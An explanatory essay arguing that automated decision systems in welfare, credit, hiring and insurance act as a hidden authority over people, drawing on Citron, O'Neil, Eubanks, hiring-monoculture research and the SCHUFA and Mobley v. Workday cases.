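# Automated decision systems as hidden authority over everyday life

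## The argument, and what an automated decision system is

An automated decision system is software whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, welfare agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit, and social media companies to choose which posts a user sees first. The organisation that uses the system is its operator, and the company that builds it or supplies a score is the vendor. Some of this software is new, but much of it follows decades-old designs that are not hard to understand.

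Some systems control access. A bank's fraud software, for example, blocks a card when a purchase does not fit the customer's habits. Others rank cases. In a busy radiology department, software scans the X-rays and moves urgent-looking ones up the list, and doctors read them in order of score instead of arrival. Others evaluate people, as when a lender's software rates a customer as a poor risk. All these examples come from *6 daily decisions you make (or don't) using AI*, an opinion piece published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in October 2025. In practice these functions overlap, since a lender's risk ratings also rank applicants, and a cut-off in that ranking determines who gets the loan.

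### The argument in five premises

A number of lawyers, social scientists and mathematicians hold that these systems already amount to a hidden authority over ordinary life. They differ in emphasis, but the argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The outputs of software settle or steer much of ordinary life.
2. Those outputs are in effect the decision, even where a human being signs it.
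3. The people affected cannot see this.
4. Nobody answers for the errors.
5. This is worse than decision by human beings.

Therefore operators owe the people affected transparency and contestability, meaning a practical ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it changed.

If people cannot see how a decision was made, and nobody answers for it when it is wrong, the case for transparency and contestability is already strong. The comparison with human beings is the most disputable premise, and the conclusion may not need it, because someone wrongly refused a benefit has a claim to reasons whether a clerk or a computer refused it. The comparison matters more for the stronger demand that operators withdraw a system altogether or meet duties that human officials never had to meet. Even if a system outperformed every clerk, it would still be an open question whether anyone had the right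 to exercise power in this way. The philosophers John Danaher and Seth Lazar have pressed this question of legitimacy.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of the argument was in place by 2008, when the legal scholar Danielle Citron wrote about American government agencies in *Technological Due Process*. Computers had once helped officials apply rules to individual cases, but she argued that they had become "the primary decision makers" and that the old safeguards of notice and a hearing no longer worked. Officials at hearings tended to presume the computer was right, and some systems kept no record of how they had reached a result.

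Her main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004. Programmers had to translate welfare policy into code, and by April 2007 they had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system. One of these rules denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer, based on income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. People who were refused could not easily tell whether the system had applied an incorrect rule or used wrong information about their circumstances.

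Colorado also offers a before-and-after comparison, which is rare in this literature. The error rate in food stamp decisions was about 2.9% before the system's launch and 7.4% in the year after it, against a national rate of 5.5%. This is good evidence that a badly built system can multiply mistakes, but weaker evidence that computers generally do worse than clerks. By Citron's account, every state had automated a significant part of its benefits work, so the lower national rate also reflects the use of computers in other states.

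*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) examined the scoring of individuals and set out remedies. It argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that individuals should get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a wrong score. *The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) gave the argument its best-known image. A black box can be a recorder, like the one in an aeroplane, or a device whose inputs and outputs are observable but whose workings are hidden. Pasquale's complaint is that companies and governments are black boxes in both senses, because they record people and then act on them through hidden processes. "Authority is increasingly expressed algorithmically", he wrote. He defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", meaning that it can be corrected, but he did not think disclosure alone would correct it. Financiers had responded to disclosure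 rules by making their transactions more complicated, and he treated transparency as a step towards intelligibility.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil brought the argument to general readers in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which identifies harmful models by their opacity, scale and damage. It opens with Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whom the Washington, D.C. school district dismissed in 2011 along with 205 others whose evaluation scores fell below a minimum. Half of Wysocki's score came from a statistical model that tried to estimate how much of her pupils' progress in tests was due to her. Her principal and the pupils' parents thought her excellent. She suspected that a previous school had inflated her pupils' earlier marks, making an ordinary year look like a decline, and newspapers found unusual numbers of erased and corrected answers at that school. A district official called the erasures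 "suggestive" but not conclusive, and the dismissal stood. O'Neil comments that the district held Wysocki to a far higher standard of proof than it had applied to the model. The complaint has force because each score rested on only twenty-five or thirty pupils, but it does not show how many of the other 205 scores were wrong, and nobody involved could have known.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that the burden of automated decision systems falls on poor people, on whom governments try them first. In *The Digital Poorhouse*, Eubanks (2018) wrote that Americans had "ceded much of that decision-making power to machines" and, except in credit reporting, had very little access to the models involved. One of her cases is Indiana, which in 2006 signed a $1.4 billion contract to replace local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. Any mistake on a form, whether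 by the applicant, the state or the contractor, could lead to a denial for "failure to cooperate". NPR (2018) reported her account of a woman named Young, who lost her benefits on that ground and with them her medication, food stamps and transport to medical appointments. Young won her appeal, but the decision came the day after she died on 1 March 2009.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Eubanks called these systems "intensifiers and amplifiers" of a treatment of the poor that goes back at least to the 1800s. This fits poorly with the fifth premise, at least in its simple form. If the software continues what caseworkers and poorhouses did, then what makes it worse has to be its reach, its speed, or the loss of a person who could have found the mistake on the form.

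Recent statements of the argument differ in tone and scope. The law professor Daniel Solove, on his TeachPrivacy blog, writes of a "tyranny of algorithms" and says that "they rule over us". *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower and more exact claim. When an operator uses a model to predict a person's future and acts on the prediction, the paper would treat the practice as illegitimate by default until the developer shows how it avoids a list of known flaws. *AI in Everyday Life* (2026) restates the whole argument in sociological terms, saying that institutions delegate their authority to systems that classify people out of sight. Its stories of applicants and claimants are composites, as it acknowledges, so they illustrate the argument without adding evidence for it.

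In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, December 2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point to the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for about thirty million Americans and use algorithms to approve and deny treatment. They write that people are "already being governed with AI", largely without notice or consent. But they add that an insurer or agency could use the same software to speed up approvals. On their view, the harm lies in the policy that the operator automates and in the concentration of power, and the fifth premise holds for some uses and fails for others.

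### What "overlord" does and does not mean

Writers who call such systems overlords are speaking figuratively, since none of the systems described here intends to rule, and a table of benefit rules has no intentions at all. People set a target, such as fewer defaults or shorter queues, and the software sorts other people accordingly.

The argument is also separate from two forecasts that resemble it. The first is that a future AI, more capable than human beings, will seize control. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, objects that talk of this kind is an "accountability sink" that draws attention away from what companies choose to do now. She may be right about the talk, but the forecast could still be true. The second is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and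 the state, humanity as a whole will slowly and perhaps irreversibly lose its influence. They are describing a possible future, and note that automated systems have so far taken over only a small amount of economic decision-making. The hidden-authority argument concerns particular people whom operators refuse, rank or flag today, and it does not depend on further progress in AI.

### Four kinds of system

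The simplest kind of automated decision system applies a fixed rule. Officials write a policy, programmers turn it into conditions, and the computer checks each case against them. In Citron's example, a medical provider bills Medicaid for twelve services where state policy generally covers ten, and the system pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances would justify the other two. The provider has to ask for a review. Fixed rules go wrong mostly when programmers translate policy into code. Federal law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps but lists six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, and a programmer in a hurry may code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

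A points score adds up answers to a set of questions. O'Neil examines one example, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a questionnaire for prisoners in use since 1995. It asks about earlier convictions, drugs and alcohol, first contact with the police, and the criminal records of friends and relatives. Statisticians gave more points to the answers most closely correlated with reoffending, and the total puts each prisoner in a high, medium or low risk group. At the time O'Neil wrote, Rhode Island used the result only to choose prisoners for programmes to reduce reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used it to guide their sentences. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the general point that one has to judge such systems within the organisations that use them.

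To build a model learned from data, developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a statistical procedure searches for the combination of facts that best predicts those outcomes. The operator then applies the resulting rule, which nobody wrote by hand, to new people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes many automated decision systems as learning patterns from a sample of the population. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in the county around Pittsburgh, rates the risk of future harm to children reported to an abuse hotline, and call screeners use the rating when they choose which reports to investigate. Its developers fitted it to records that the county has kept since 1999. Those records cover families who have used public services, so middle-class families hardly appear in them. Eubanks argues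 that the tool confuses "parenting while poor" with poor parenting.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest kind. Developers train them on large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. Users can ask almost anything, with no fixed form to fill in and no list of points to inspect. Judges have begun to consult them. A Colombian judge did so publicly in 2023, and the American federal judge Kevin Newsom followed a year later, asking for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. Schneier on Security notes that judges may not have to disclose such use. Whether a chatbot counts as an automated decision system in these cases depends on how much its answer influences the ruling, which outsiders can seldom tell.

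### A scorecard, worked through

Points scores are the easiest kind to break down into parts. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points and adds 40 for each year at the current address, up to five years. It subtracts 60 for each missed payment and 2 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use. It accepts anyone who reaches 560. An applicant has lived at the same address for two years, has missed one payment and is using 40% of the limit.

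| Item | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 500 |
| Years at address | 2 | +80 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −60 |
| Credit limit in use | 40% | −80 |
| **Score** | | **440** |

The lender refuses a loan to any applicant who scores below 560. This score is the threshold, the point at which the outcome changes. An applicant with 559 points gets the same refusal as one with 300, although the first needed only one more point.

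Someone chose every figure in the card. With five years at the same address and nothing else changed, this applicant would score exactly 560 and get the loan. Lawyers and computer scientists call this kind of statement a counterfactual explanation. A clean payment record would bring the score only to 500. On this card, three more years in one place are therefore worth two missed payments, which disadvantages people who move often for work. A lender that dropped the address question and gave all applicants the full 200 points would have accepted this one. O'Neil wrote that "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2016), and on this card the opinions are easy to see. Lenders can also derive the weights from past borrowers' records, but someone still has to choose the records, the questions and the point at which late payment counts as default.

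A threshold can lead to two kinds of mistake. If the applicant with 440 points would have repaid, the refusal is a false positive, because the system wrongly flagged a sound borrower as a bad risk. The term is confusing when the result is a refusal, but "positive" refers to the suspicion of bad risk. A false negative is a borrower who clears 560 and then defaults.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Suppose 200 applicants score between 500 and 559, of whom 160 would repay and 40 would not. Lowering the threshold from 560 to 500 removes 160 false positives and adds 40 false negatives. If a default costs the lender as much as it earns on four good loans, the lender neither gains nor loses from the change. If a default costs five times as much as a good loan earns, the lender is better off keeping the threshold at 560 and refusing all 200, including the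 160 who would repay. This calculation leaves out the harm that refusal does to the applicants.

The lender can also see only one of the two mistakes. Defaults appear in its accounts, but the 160 people who would have repaid never received loans, so its records don't distinguish their refusals from correct ones. O'Neil makes the same point about employers who screen applicants by credit score and never find out how many good workers they have turned away.

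## How much software decides, and how few systems do the deciding

The first premise is that software decides or influences much of ordinary life. Nobody has counted these decisions. Some governments publish lists of the systems they run, and surveys record whether employers use hiring software, but neither shows how many people get a different outcome because of a system's output.

### What government registers count

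American federal agencies have to list their uses of AI. The inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The list covers every stage of development, and many of these uses do not yet affect anyone. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a higher total for 2024, so its growth figure is 69% instead of 105%. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA, whose entries had risen by roughly 2,260%, to 425.

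Most of these uses arguably have little to do with authority over anybody. Agencies classed only 445 of them, about 12%, as "high-impact", and even that group includes a voice bot for a veterans' call centre and a tool for summarising clinical records.

The opposite objection is that the inventory leaves out the most important uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, other agencies may omit national security uses, and Brookings notes that nothing in the inventory covers the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that President Trump set up in 2025. The definition of a serious use, which agencies must flag, has also narrowed, from systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome in 2024 to only those that form "the principal basis" for it in 2025. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded,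 nine of them law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The second premise contradicts that reason, so the inventory cannot be used to settle which is right. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed, agencies had not supplied all the required information about how they control the risks.

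The Dutch government's Algorithm Register covers fixed rules as well as AI, and had 1,424 entries in April 2026. The ten most recently changed entries included a model of bicycle traffic, a tool for recording hearings, and a trial of Microsoft's Copilot that was classed as "impactful". They also included a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers, and a system that matches people to jobs. The operator had classed the job-matching system as high-risk but left the impact assessment field empty.

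The register is growing fast, from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to the Dutch interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In that letter, the ministry decided against a legal duty to register for the time being and asked government auditors to check how complete the entries were. The transparency group Open State Foundation (2024) had estimated that after two years agencies had published 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. Any such estimate is rough because nobody has counted the total, but on the same basis the register would still have held only about 4% in April 2026.

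Some of the gaps are in sensitive areas. The finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the benefits agency would not register its algorithms until 2026, although a scandal over childcare benefits had created much of the demand for transparency. In another letter to the chamber, ministers explained that agencies may withhold some algorithms, or publish them without the risk indicators that people could exploit.

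Agencies may also fail to recognise the automated systems they use. In 2025 researchers asked Dutch public bodies about automated risk selection, where software picks files for staff to examine. The bodies replied that an employee always studies the file before anyone makes a decision, but that the decision letter does not mention the software. According to the ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the researchers suspected that some bodies were using such tools without identifying them as risk selection. The study was small, and the ministry warns against generalising from it.

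Both objections are right, and both arise because registers count each system once, however much it decides. A bicycle model is one entry, and so is software that checks every claim for a benefit. If the number of entries doubles, the effect on people could be large or almost nothing.

### What is known about employers

Neither list covers private lenders, insurers or employers. Hiring is the most researched of the three, but the usual figures for it are weak. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) states that over 90% of American employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, citing a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) states that 62% of British companies use AI in hiring, citing a trade magazine. Such surveys count a company the same way whether its software rejects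 most applicants or only sorts them for a recruiter who reads every application.

Bommasani and colleagues also obtained much better data, the records of a single vendor, Pymetrics. It asked job applicants to play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least fifty of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and Pymetrics recommended those who scored at least 0.5. Between December 2018 and December 2022, its models scored about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, 41.8% of applications scored too low to be recommended.

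The paper treats "not recommended" as a rejection. It has no data on what the employers did next, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, and recruiters could hardly have read them all. So the first premise looks sound for initial screening at large companies. The case for it in lending and insurance still rests on particular examples, such as the Medicare Advantage insurers.

### When many operators use one system

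The pymetrics records also show how many employers can depend on one vendor. A larger vendor, HireVue, had over 60% of the hundred biggest American companies as clients in 2023, according to a trade publication that Bommasani and colleagues cite. O'Neil writes that one company after another turned down Kyle Behm for a job. He later learned that they all used the same hiring test, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Another applicant makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit against the software company Workday.

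In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman ask what is wrong with this. They begin with a single employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They call the rule arbitrary because it serves the employer's own aims badly. But employers do not owe it to applicants to run their businesses well, so they think the rule by itself wrongs nobody. Rejecting people for their race would wrong them, and so might breaking a promise to judge them on other criteria, but the wrong would then be the discrimination or the broken promise.

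Machine learning can produce arbitrary rules by accident. If the few graduates of some college in the training data happened to be poor employees, a model may mark down everyone who went there. Those graduates can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but if most of an industry uses it, they lose most of their chances of working in that industry. Creel and Hellman argue that so large a harm needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, while a rule that increases employers' profits has some, though perhaps not enough. Standard tests of fairness between groups can miss the problem, because the people shut out need not have a race or sex in common. Competition between vendors may not solve it either, since rivals who train their models on the same data can reproduce the same mistakes.

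The argument applies to operators who are free to choose their own criteria. But a person who meets the legal conditions for a benefit has a right to it, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs them. They also usually have no other agency to apply to.

### The arithmetic

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. If the employers share a model and a threshold, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all ten, so the chance is 1 in 2.

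| How the ten employers screen | Share of applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) |
| Five share a system, five are independent | 1 in 64 (1.6%) |
| Two independent systems, five employers on each | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| One system | 1 in 2 (50%) |

In every row, applicants average five acceptances and five rejections. Sharing a system changes only how these are distributed among applicants. In the last row, half the applicants get ten acceptances and the other half get none.

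Real decisions are never fully independent, because some applicants are better than others. Suppose half the applicants are strong and each employer rejects 20% of them, while the other half are weak and each employer rejects 80% of them. Every employer still rejects half of all applicants and decides separately, but about 5.4% of applicants are now rejected by all ten, more than fifty times as many as in the first row. So a high rate of universal rejection doesn't by itself show that a shared system is making shared mistakes.

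### Measurements

Researchers call the effect outcome homogenization, a term from a 2022 paper by Bommasani, Creel and others. Bommasani and colleagues have since measured it in the pymetrics records. The models rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 1 in 6,000. That comparison is crude, because people who apply for ten jobs may choose harder ones. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rates of the positions concerned and still found universal rejection more common than chance would predict, whatever the number of applications.

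Employers seldom used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, and few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Shared data is the likelier cause. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance carried over to applications to its other clients during that time.

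The researchers could also rerun the models, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. They scored 939 applicants on 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications only to positions linked to a person's actual choices by shared applicants. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

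The same records show how pooling data across positions can hide differences between racial groups. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. American regulators generally check whether a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, and the pooled rates pass that test easily. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law appears to let vendors pool their data this way.

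None of this shows that the rejected people would have done the jobs well. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, or of whether the games predict performance at work. The models may have agreed because they were all detecting the same real weakness in these applicants.

Bone and colleagues looked for the effect in language models, which employers are beginning to use to read applications. They tested two versions of ten models with publicly downloadable weights, each from a different developer. The base version is trained only to continue text, and the post-trained version is trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two invented applicants and had it choose one to call back. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest different races, sexes and ages. The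 test used 760 pairs across 76 occupations, and each model made 121,600 choices.

An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants in this way, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, the figure would be about 1%. Most of the added agreement was unrelated to race, sex or age, and the post-trained models also responded more to how well an applicant's skills and experience fitted the vacancy. But eight of the ten became harsher towards older applicants after post-training. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

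The 17.3% measures how far the models agree, not how many people would be left without work. Each applicant faced one rival for one vacancy, and all ten models judged the same pair from the same short profiles. A person who lost that comparison could still beat the next rival. The finding about age is more worrying because only the apparent age and the name changed in the age comparison, while the qualifications stayed the same.

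### Do human employers agree just as much?

Prejudices shared by human employers could also get an applicant with the wrong name or accent refused everywhere, but data from one large experiment show little sign of this. Patrick Kline and others sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues later grouped applications with matching names and other personal traits, and found that the share that got no call back was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Kline's team did find discrimination against Black applicants, but it varied greatly from company to company.

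This evidence weakens the reply, but less than it seems to. Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that lead sensible employers to agree, whereas Pymetrics dealt with real people, whose abilities differ. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening software as well, so the experiment does not isolate human judgement. It shows only that prejudice varied among large employers, and that an applicant rejected by one had some reason to apply to another.

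*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that with a fixed number of jobs, a shared system changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. Suppose two firms have one job each and there are three candidates. If both firms rank Ann first, Ben second and Cal third, the first firm hires Ann, the second hires Ben, and Cal gets nothing. If the firms use different rankings, someone else may miss out, but it will still be one person. The table above gives a different impression because in it, employers can accept everyone who passes, so more variety seems to create more jobs.

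For jobs this is a strong reply. It is weaker for loans, because a lender with a threshold can approve everyone who clears it, and a person whom one lender misjudges may gain from a second lender that judges differently. It also doesn't settle whether the same people lose every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent system would take account of new qualifications and recent work, but the reuse of game results for 330 days shows that real systems can be slow to reflect change. They also answer that varied systems can keep leaving out the same person. If one firm always prefers Ann and the other always prefers Cal, Ben never gets a job even though both rank him second.

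They also argue that shared systems make discrimination easier to trace, because investigators know where to look when one ranking determines the outcomes. Tracing it is much harder when outcomes depend on dozens of rankings and on the order in which firms hire. Shared systems therefore make it easier to hold operators accountable for their errors, provided that somebody has access to the system.

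### Varying or randomising decisions

Creel and Hellman would prevent any one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms adapt models with their own data instead of the same public datasets. The best argument for variety may be that it improves the decisions. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms can each use a private system or a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared system whatever the other does. But if both use it, the two people they hire can be worse on average than if both had used private systems, because independent judgements bring in more information. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but note that a single system could average many different models and do at least as well, if such a system could be built in practice.

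Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening. Suppose the ten employers in the table share one model, but each picks at random one in ten of the applicants it would have rejected and has a recruiter read those applications too. An applicant below the threshold now has a 35% chance of being screened out by all ten, down from 100%. The share of all applicants screened out by every employer falls from 50% to about 17%, and each employer reads 55 out of every 100 applications instead of 50. Each employer has to draw separately, because if a vendor drew once for all ten, the share would fall only to 45%.

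Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this helps much. An applicant gains little if a recruiter reads the application and then rejects it, and one who gets the job takes it from somebody else. They also question whether fairness calls for a lottery when some candidates are better qualified. If the ideal chances for two people were 90% and 10%, choosing the first would come closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. The case for a lottery is strongest near the threshold, where scores barely differ between the people on either side. It does not extend to welfare, because claimants who meet the conditions are legally entitled to the payment, and drawing lots would deny it to some of them.

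## When a score counts as a decision

The second premise is that a system's output is in effect the decision, even when a person signs it. Whether this is true depends partly on how often people depart from the output and partly on whom the law treats as having decided. Courts in Europe and the United States have faced the legal question in cases where the company that produced a score said that its customers made the decisions.

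### Decision, recommendation and filter

A decision settles what happens to a person. A recommendation is advice to somebody who can still choose otherwise, and a filter determines which cases anybody looks at. The lender's scorecard described earlier, with its threshold of 560, could be any of these. If the computer sends a refusal to the applicant with 440 points, the score is a decision. If a loan officer sees the 440 and chooses whether to lend, the score is a recommendation. If the officer receives only the files that reached 560, the score is a filter, and the officer never decides anything about this applicant.

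Whether a score counts as a decision matters because the law often places duties on whoever decides. A vendor can say it only supplies information and owes the applicant nothing. The operator may owe an explanation, but it cannot explain a score it bought. Both companies may be describing their roles accurately, yet the applicant cannot get an explanation from either.

### SCHUFA: one company scores, another refuses

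SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan, and passes this score to lenders. The calculation assumes that people behave like others who share their characteristics. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

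SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already a decision.

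The question arose under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", but only if the decision has "legal effects" for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. On a strict reading, an operator could avoid the article by having an employee approve each result.

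In December 2023 the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges found the concept of a decision broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

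This reasoning makes the word "solely" much less of an obstacle. A loan officer may make the final refusal, but no human takes part in calculating the score from the data. Once the score counts as the decision, the officer's signature no longer takes the case outside Article 22.

The judges also considered what would follow if only the bank were deciding. Under the GDPR, whoever makes automated decisions must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank might have to give this information but generally does not have it, and SCHUFA, which does, would not have to give it because it would not be making the decision. The CJEU called this "a lacuna in legal protection" and interpreted the article to close it. The gap alone would be a weak reason for that reading, since legislators sometimes leave gaps on purpose. It is a stronger reason here because the GDPR does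 not define "decision" and, according to its preamble, a decision "may include a measure".

More awkwardly, the legal status of SCHUFA's work now depends on what other companies do with it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that a score's effect depends mainly on how lenders behave. The same score could count as a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a threshold, but only as information if the bank reads the whole file. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. The ruling sets no percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

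### What Article 22 allows

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. But an operator may decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In all three cases, on the CJEU's reading, the person can at least have a human intervene, state their own view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

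The article therefore permits much automated decision-making, and SCHUFA's scoring could still be lawful. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law could authorise the scoring, and doubted it was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and does not mention their production. If the provision did not authorise the scoring, SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it did.

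OQ's case established that a credit bureau can owe an explanation directly to the person it scores. The CJEU did not find that her score was wrong or that she should have had the loan. It later addressed what such explanations must contain in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the European Commission has since proposed rewording Article 22.

### Mobley v. Workday: the allegations

The American case concerns Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He says he has applied for more than a hundred jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and was turned down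 every time. One job closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

A rejection at that hour suggests that nobody read the application. It does not show which software was responsible, because a fixed rule written by the employer, such as one excluding anyone without a certain certificate, would work just as fast.

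The central product in the case is Candidate Skills Match. According to Workday's answers to written questions, it extracts the skills named in a job advertisement and in an application, works out how far they match, and shows the employer one of six labels: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Employers can switch the feature on or off. As described, it does not reject anyone. But according to the complaint, Workday stated on its website that its software could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Dispositioning a candidate means settling the status of the application, which can include rejecting it.

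### Taking part in the decision

American discrimination law binds employers and "any agent" of an employer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday fell into any category the law covers. In July 2024 she let an amended version go ahead. She ruled that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had handed over to it the work of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. According to Mobley, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" and did more than mechanically apply the employers' criteria.

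She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. An employer that sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty is discriminating, but neither the company that made the spreadsheet program nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is its agent. The test is therefore about the vendor's responsibility, and an employer that uses software to apply its own unlawful rule remains responsible for that rule.

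Like the CJEU, Lin argued from a gap in protection. She asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them. The lawyers accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Workday replied that any gap was for Congress to fill, and she answered that Congress had already filled it with the words "any agent".

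The American gap is narrower than the German one. An employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even if it didn't intend to. Lawyers quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) warn employers that they are responsible for their vendors' mistakes. But an applicant in Mobley's position would have to sue a hundred employers one by one, and because each had rejected him only once or twice, a pattern would be visible only at the vendor.

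Lin had to treat Mobley's factual allegations as true at this stage, so she made no finding that Workday's tools reject anyone or disadvantage any group. She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claim of disproportionate disadvantage to proceed. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

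In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged forty or over to join the age claim as a group, in the District Court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday objected that it did not recommend or screen out applicants, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin answered that taking part in a decision includes more than automatically rejecting people. For example, a "low" label from Candidate Skills Match could mean that the software had not recommended an applicant.

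Lin defined the group by three conditions. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. And either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. How much weight each employer gave the result did not matter at this stage. She left open whether any label below "strong" counts as a refusal to recommend, and told the two sides to try to agree on a definition.
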